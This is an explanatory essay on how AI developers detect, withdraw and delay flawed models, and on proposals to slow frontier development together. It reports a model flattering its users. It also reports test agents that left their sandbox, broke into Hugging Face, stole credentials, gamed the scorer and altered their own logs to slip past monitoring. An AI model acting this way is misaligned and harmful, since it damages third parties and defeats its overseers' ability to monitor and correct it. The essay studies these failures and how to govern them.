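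The problem came from how the update was trained. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

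Before launch, the combined update generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it.

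Before OpenAI launched the update, some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test scores and satisfied users, and went ahead with the launch. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI used users' approval both to train the model and, in the A/B test, to check the result. If the ratings favoured flattery, both would favour it. Running the same test on more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. A longer test might have helped if it had measured something else, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published earlier that week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

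OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI had taken about three days to detect the problem and less than two to reverse it. It could move this fast because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version.

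The harm is much harder to measure. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI did not estimate how many were harmed. If one in 100,000 of them acted on bad advice during those days, that would be 5,000 people, and restoring the old model would not reverse what they had done. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

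OpenAI's longer account, on 2 May, mentioned the testers' doubts, which the shorter one had left out, and announced changes that deal with them directly. OpenAI would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it had only people's impressions to go on and the A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, let some volunteers try certain models early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

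These are real improvements, and OpenAI made them because of a failure in public use. But testers had already warned OpenAI before the release, and it learned how seriously to take them only after 500 million people were using the product.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and the tests ran without the filters that block such work in public products. Most of the dates below come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

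| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet when they are not allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 8–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, with the worst of it from 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
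| 19 July | An OpenAI monitor raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to learn that it was the source. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, so the victim stopped the failure well before the developer understood it. If the staff on call had stopped the evaluation on 27 June, it would have ended 11 days before the main attack. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In the formula, *s* was low because people saw the signals and didn't act on them.

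The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that much of this happened within 13 hours. The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its own monitoring tool. OpenAI (2026) found that they had also entered accounts on four other online services.

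Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also advised users to replace their access tokens. The company had reported the attack to the police, and it found no tampering with the public models or software packages it distributes. Replacing credentials makes the stolen ones useless, but nobody can undo the exposure of private data. In this case, the company that obtained the data admitted its role and cooperated, which a criminal would not have done.

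The agents' behaviour also limited the damage. Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, noticed that the agent had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. No safeguard at either company had forced it to do that, so OpenAI couldn't count on the next agent doing the same.

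A review before release could not have caught any of this, because the harm came from the kind of test that informs such reviews. OpenAI also never planned to release the prototype that did most of the work. Its later guidelines on safety cases for training partly address this gap.

Finding out why the agents attacked Hugging Face took longer than stopping them. OpenAI first said the agents were looking for the solutions to their test problems. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood reported that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers. About 700 agents took part, and some altered the records of what they had done. Monitoring that relies on such records can miss this kind of failure, whereas users of the sycophantic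 GPT-4o could see its flattery directly.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, but its investigation found that the cause went beyond one model. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting faults in their environment. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke in to copy the original and was rewarded for completing the task. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, as Fortune (2026) reported, and tightened its monitoring and network controls. But another model got out on 20 September, so OpenAI had reversed the July incident without fully removing the conditions that made it possible.

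Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests because of configuration errors (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026; Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Anthropic discovered one case from January only in August, after scanning about 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

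Lawmakers responded mainly by trying to make models easier to shut down. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. This would shorten *R*, but OpenAI already had the means to stop its agents and didn't know that it needed to. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report only certain serious events that happen outside structured testing. The law might therefore not have required a report of the break-in that its sponsors cited.

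European law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market, as The Next Web points out. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after 15 states had told it to preserve its documents. These steps may later reveal more about what happened.

### Published weights

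A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use downloaded copies or shut them down. It also can't limit requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards or investigate abuse on those copies, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a developer cannot guarantee that users will install a corrected version.

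According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of published models specifically to disable their safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also unintentionally erode a model's safety training, so a model that was safe on release may become unsafe even when a careful business fine-tunes it.

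In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of an open-weight model because it could not recall the model after release. Sam Altman had planned to release it the following week, but announced that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote (quoted in Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research on the model, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

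OpenAI released two open-weight models that August. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a determined attacker could fine-tune the models to remove their refusals or make them more harmful, and that OpenAI would have no way to add safeguards or revoke access. Before release, OpenAI therefore tested the larger model differently from its hosted models. Its staff fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and concluded that it still fell short of the High threshold.

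OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned model with models anyone could already download. In most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned model's score without any special training. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge an irreversible release because it counts only the harm the release adds. But if every developer compares its model with the latest open one, each may release something slightly more dangerous than the last, and the total increase could be large.

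The formula gives an idea of how much more careful a developer should be with open weights. In the hosted example, the developer withdrew the model in two days and the expected number of harmful events was 300. If the same model were published and people used it in the same way for two years, *R* would be 730 days and *N* would be 73,100. For the expected harm to be the same, the fault would have to be about 240 times less likely in the published model. The true factor is probably smaller, since people move to newer models and learn to defend themselves, but it would be larger if removing the safeguards raised the daily rate. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also says that open weights call for a different margin of safety, and notes that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for them.

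Open weights can also help people repair damage. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that it said would normally take days. It ran the model on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the logs weren't sent anywhere else.

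Open models also limit what a developer gains by withdrawing a hosted one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, withdrawing a model because it is good at something dangerous probably gives defenders less than a year before people can download a model with a similar ability.

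### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension under its export control powers. Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and switched off both models for everyone that evening. Customers could still use its weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

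Restoring the models took longer. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, confirmed the end of the restrictions four days later.

Whether the withdrawal prevented any harm is disputed. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. If so, switching off Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. Organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence also lost access to it. The government had to act before anyone had settled how serious the bypass was, and it can lift a suspension later.

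Distrust between Anthropic and the government made this harder to judge. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models, and Anthropic was already fighting that decision. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by stressing how dangerous its models were. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

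*Deployment Corrections* (2023) had warned that developers have reputational, financial and legal reasons not to withdraw a model. It advised them to prepare by setting specific thresholds for responding to incidents and making clear in contracts that customers may lose access. With a threshold agreed in advance, Anthropic and the government could have argued only about whether the bypass had crossed it, and not also about where to set it.

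After the suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to find. For the worst cases, such as a bypass that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic would begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. The proposal would speed up the decision to act, but a developer would still have to learn that the bypass exists.

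Anthropic also sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past such a filter usually reaches only those requests, so the company has time to repair it before anyone reaches something dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which means the filters also refuse more legitimate work. The margin makes it safer to learn about failures after release, but does not speed up their detection. It works only against misuse that a filter can detect, and would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery.

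### When learning after the fact is acceptable

| Failure | Detection | Reversal after detection | Harm in the meantime | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | Less than 2 days | Bad advice to an unknown number of users | Choices people made on that advice |
| Hugging Face break-in | 12 days for OpenAI; sooner for Hugging Face | 2 days for Hugging Face | Control of servers; theft of credentials and private code | Exposure of private data |
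| Bypass of Fable 5's filters | Within 3 days of release | Hours to switch off; under 3 weeks to repair and restore | No known attack | Lost access for customers |
| Dangerous fault in published weights | Depends on outsiders | Never complete | Could continue for years | Copies already downloaded |

A developer can reasonably leave a failure to be found in use if the harm from each event is limited, somebody notices quickly, and withdrawing or repairing the model stops the harm. All three conditions are necessary, because strength in one often can't make up for weakness in another. If nobody notices a failure for three months, being able to shut the model down in an hour won't prevent the harm done in that time, and even quick detection comes too late if a single event could kill thousands of people.

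Staged release doesn't make up for slow detection either. Suppose the developer in the earlier example first gives its model to 1 per cent of users for a week. Dangerous advice then occurs once a day instead of 100 times, so far fewer cases happen while the developer is withdrawing the model. But if only one case in 100 leads to action, the developer has about a 7 per cent chance of finding the fault that week. It will probably find nothing and release the model to everyone. Staging works well for faults that people notice at once, as many did with GPT-4o's flattery. For less noticeable faults, the developer has to raise *s*, for example by reading a sample of conversations or asking the people affected.

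Agents make a fast response more important. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their damage in 13 hours, and *Deployment Corrections* had already warned that automated systems can fail faster than people respond. OpenAI's August rules allow an hour for raising and checking an alert, which is short enough to interrupt an attack of that length but may be too long when the harm is a single action, such as publishing a secret.

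The same model can meet these conditions for one kind of failure and not for another. A hosted chatbot's odd tone is easy to notice and reverse, while its help with a biological weapon might stay hidden until somebody used the weapon. A developer short of time before a release could sort possible failures by how it would detect each one and what it could still do by then. It could rely mostly on early users to catch problems with tone, and spend the review window on dangers it would discover too late to put right. This sorting takes some hazard analysis, but much less than a full safety case, and most of it would apply to the next model.

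## Whether a developer can take longer than its competitors

A developer may need more weeks than its schedule allows to find dangers it would otherwise discover too late, while its competitors keep releasing models. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race. If they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

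### The competitive argument

A developer that delays a release loses customers and revenue, and with them some of its influence over other companies and governments. People who argue against delay add that competitors are less careful and won't slow down because somebody else has. If so, a cautious developer that falls behind may leave the world less safe than if it had released its model on time.

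Suppose two developers have the same number of customers. Customers of the less careful one cause ten serious incidents a year, and customers of the careful one cause *c*. The careful developer can halve its own rate by delaying, but a fraction *f* of its customers will then move to the competitor. The yearly total changes from *c* + 10 to

(*c*/2)(1 − *f*) + 10(1 + *f*)

The new total is lower only if *f* is less than *c*/(20 − *c*).

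| Careful developer's incidents a year before the delay | Delay reduces the total if the developer loses |
|---|---|
| 10 (no safer than its competitor) | Any share short of all its customers |
| 4 | Less than 25% of its customers |
| 1 | Less than about 5% of its customers |

The competitive argument works best for a developer that is already much safer than its competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell which developer that is, and every developer has a motive to think it is that developer.

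The model covers only harm that customers do with released AI models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm came from OpenAI's own testing. A pause removes that kind of risk at the developer that pauses, and raises it elsewhere only if competitors respond by doing more training or by training less carefully.

### How the argument entered company policy

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, and it would have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

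OpenAI's clause on relaxing its rules makes sense if a competitor already sells a model with the same dangerous ability, because withholding the ability then protects fewer people. The comparison with the competitor is a weak condition, since the clause applies only when the competitor's safeguards are poor. The condition on overall risk is much stricter, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it. If several developers had such a clause, one could relax its rules because of a reckless competitor and another could then relax its rules because the first had, even if each honestly judged that its own step added little risk.

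In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them. According to the new policy, as quoted by Axios, if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong mitigations, "that could result in a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it both considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. A developer in the lead has the least to lose by waiting, so this narrower promise applies mainly when the competitive argument against pausing is weakest.

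Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change suggested methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also feared that, without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Some critics had lost confidence earlier. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards without fully defining the fourth, despite a 2023 promise to do so first. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy defined the thresholds for the fourth level. Anthropic had not published the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise also covered.

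Anthropic's reasoning about a lone pause may be correct, but a promise to pause also gives competitors a reason to slow down, since they can do so without losing ground to the company that made it. Anthropic removed that reason when it withdrew its promise.

### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, OpenAI slowed down on its own. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather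 evidence about the models' behaviour. Much of the work on Astra also remained paused until staff could move it to more secure systems.

OpenAI required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. It estimated that monitoring takes additional computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. This is a much smaller share of OpenAI's total computing, most obviously because the total includes pre-training.

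According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. Its rules required it to stop work on a Critical model until it had adequate safeguards, so the pause was less voluntary than it looked. Although OpenAI could have changed those rules, which it wrote, or stretched its reading of the test results, it did neither.

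Anthropic took the opposite position that week. On 14 August it published a 186-page report concluding that its most capable models did not require a pause if staff followed the safeguards it described. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called the two companies' positions a "script flip", because Anthropic had usually been more cautious than OpenAI. Both companies were preparing to go public. Different models can need different treatment, and Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Still, Anthropic's conclusion depended on its safeguards working, and its models had already broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

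Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the pause was a good sign and could be a guide for later cases. She thought it important that a company take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable safety standard. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment inside the company.

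OpenAI slowed down twice more that autumn, halting training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days and cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Mathur reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, the company had also postponed some launches and the full internal deployment of one advanced model.

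These decisions show that a leading developer can slow down for weeks without its competitors doing the same. The hazard analysis that Robinson and the safety engineers want could take months, and no frontier developer has accepted a delay that long on its own.

### What the delays cost

OpenAI has described the cost of its August measures as great and the cost of its September pause as real, but it has given no figure for either. The effect on its releases is hard to see from outside. GPT-6 Astra went on sale 16 days after OpenAI announced the two-week pause, and two cheaper models followed in the same month. A delay to the largest training run would affect later models, so the full effect may not be visible until 2027.

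Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's movement in a newly listed share can have many causes, and investors were reacting to everything they learned that day, but the rise is at least hard to reconcile with the idea that investors always punish caution.

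The government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June is a rough test of how a short absence from the market affects a developer. Anthropic's best public model was unavailable for more than two weeks, and five months later investors bought the company's shares in the largest initial public offering on record. But customers could still use Anthropic's weaker models, and a company that repeatedly lagged a few months behind its competitors would probably lose more.

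Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor, a complete stop of six weeks would use up about half the lead. METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so losing six weeks of progress now would be equivalent to losing about 12 weeks then. Both calculations overstate the setback because Anthropic delayed only pre-training and continued its other research on a smaller scale.

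Caution can also bring commercial benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices help a company recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Freedman made a similar point about OpenAI: he thinks more of its researchers would have left without the pause. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he also writes that Anthropic has given up revenue and substantial parts of its lead for its mission.

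In November, Business Today relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some staff at both companies feared executives would put commercial interests ahead of caution. Anthropic responded that it may hold back releases even at a commercial cost.

### Proposals to slow down together

If all developers would accept a slower pace as long as the others did, they mainly need a way to check on one another. If each would rather race whatever the others do, somebody must also be able to impose penalties. OpenAI's leaders describe their own position in the first way. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complain of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

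That September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators could verify the developers' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wanted to act now because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and because he feared that more capable agents with the faults seen in the Hugging Face break-in could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

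Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models then couldn't act as agents and safety researchers had little to study. He now believes that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. Financial Express reported in *‘We must slow the pace’: Anthropic CEO urges AI slowdown* (2026) that Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him the same day.

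Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, sets out principles for a law. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block training, internal use or release. The law would also cover embedded evaluators, AI systems that improve their successors, and the general pace of development.

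A few hours later Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them as safeguards improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. To pass the first, it would have to show that people can still monitor what the model does. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the two plans is that Amodei would have the law decide, while OpenAI would rely on an agreement among the developers. OpenAI's essay does not specify where the first limit would lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

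OpenAI supports some regulation. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national rules that are based on what models can do and apply only to the few developers at the frontier. Lehane also promised to begin building voluntary standards with other developers, with or without government support. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Altman has since said the companies agreed to establish standards under the White House Accords, a set of commitments on advanced AI. The companies have not yet said publicly which body would set a limit and decide whether anyone had crossed it.

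### What the limits would measure

Developers can't agree on a limit without a measure that works for all of them. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity, also called the pre-training loss, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. If these are natural logarithms, as usual, the models gave the correct next token an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 37%, 40% and over 45%, respectively.

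Those small steps came with large changes in ability, including the recent advances in mathematics and hacking. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The best reason for using such a measure is that a fall in the loss could be a sign of an ability nobody had foreseen, which a benchmark would miss because it only detects abilities somebody thought to test.

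In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that this measure misses too much because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pre-training loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

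| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That could make models less safe, because flawed rewards teach them to chase scores, as OpenAI found when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

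Kaplan would combine benchmarks run after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a wait before a developer uses a new model to build the next. Mowshowitz identifies another problem with perplexity: developers' scores aren't directly comparable because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently.

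The two companies' positions are closer than this exchange suggests, since OpenAI also wants other evaluations alongside perplexity. But Kaplan's version of the limits depends more on judgement, and developers may not stop at a limit if they can't agree on whether it has been reached. A limit based on a single number is easier to enforce, though it may apply to the wrong model.

### China, antitrust law and the White House

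Even an effective agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. They learn from American models by training on their outputs, by copying methods that have already worked, and through leaks and theft.

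The effect of a slowdown depends on whether it delays releases or development. If American developers held each finished model back for six more months while continuing to build new ones, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. The article concludes that the real gap would probably stay the same and might grow. If the United States instead restricted how much computing its developers could use, or their use of AI in research, it would lose some of its lead, but probably not all.

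The estimate for release delays is the more optimistic one, but it assumes that Chinese developers get most of their help from released models. A stolen copy of an unreleased model would undo the benefit, which is one reason Anthropic and OpenAI worked on security during their pauses. Delaying a release also doesn't limit the dangers of training and internal use. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and cites the lead over China as an argument against it. His own six-week delay uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the 6 to 12 months he estimates for that lead.

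American antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle to a private agreement, because a joint promise by competitors to delay products could look like an illegal agreement to limit supply. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Amodei therefore wants the government to support some forms of coordination, which the Associated Press reports could mean waivers. Companies have more freedom to agree on how to test a model than on when to release it, and a law requiring every developer to wait would largely avoid the antitrust problem.

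Such a law would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress to override his veto. On his first day back in office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration has since become more interested in testing models, but it has kept that testing voluntary.

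### What governments require before a release

CAISI, the American testing institute, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. The Commerce Department announced no minimum period for the tests.

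An executive order of 2 June 2026 told officials to write a framework for reviewing frontier models within 60 days. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that developers have "up to 30 days" before a release to submit a model. Because this is an upper limit, a much shorter review could satisfy it. The order also rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. The administration went over a draft with companies on 4 August but kept it secret, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that secret, voluntary rules can't regulate such an important technology. The government did stop a release in June, but it used export controls, which are separate from this process.

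California's SB 53 requires developers to produce a transparency report and to notify the state of serious incidents, but it sets no review period, and nobody has to approve the transparency report. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less, many of them far less. Those releases fall outside the definition unless his figures leave out some of the later training.

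New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, and they can show that they have done so by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on a model by the time the model goes on sale. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model afterwards but doesn't approve it beforehand.

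| Measure | Whom it covers | Minimum time for review | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Companies that signed | None announced | Access for government testers |
| June 2026 order and August framework | Companies that choose to take part | None; up to 30 days | Early submission of the model |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | None | Public report by the day of release |
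| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None | Published framework and incident reports |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed | A benchmark of 20 working days for most outside evaluations | Report to the AI Office by the day of release |

Only the EU's code specifies how long testers should normally have, and developers can depart from that guidance. OpenAI signed the code in 2025 and still gave Apollo three days with GPT-6 Astra.

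Diario TI reports that Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait at least 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to build its successor. That is far longer than the 14 days Anthropic is trying out voluntarily, but no company would lose ground to an American competitor by observing it, because the law would apply to every developer. It would cover only the use of a model in AI research, so a developer could still release the model to the public during the wait if it passed the other tests.
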